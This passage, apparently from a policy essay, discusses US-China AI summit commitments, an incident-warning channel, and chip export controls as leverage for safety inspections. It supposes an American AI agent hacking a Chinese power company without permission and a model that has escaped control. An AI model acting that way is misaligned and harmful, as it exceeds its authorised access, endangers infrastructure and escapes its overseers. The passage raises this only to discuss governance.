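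Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reproduces a vaguer account from China's state news agency. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on super intelligence. It doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but doesn't list them.

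None of these commitments requires either country to slow down or to pay for shared defences. The incident channel could still prevent a war if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's permission. But the problem Ding describes is most direct here, because the government receiving the warning is the rival. Telling China that an American model had escaped would reveal that the model existed and some of what it could do. The governments could make honest reports more likely by agreeing in advance to share only a short list of facts, such as which systems are at risk and how to protect them, and to leave out any description of the model.

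The United States also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new restrictions will test the improvement in relations. Chip controls resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but a country could escape those limits by joining the treaty and phasing out CFCs. A Chinese company can't currently regain access to the best American chips by proving that it develops AI safely. If the United States offered some access in return for inspections, the controls would give China a reason to accept safety rules. The offer would have to be small enough and closely monitored enough that American officials didn't fear losing their lead. It would also become less attractive as China's own chips improved.
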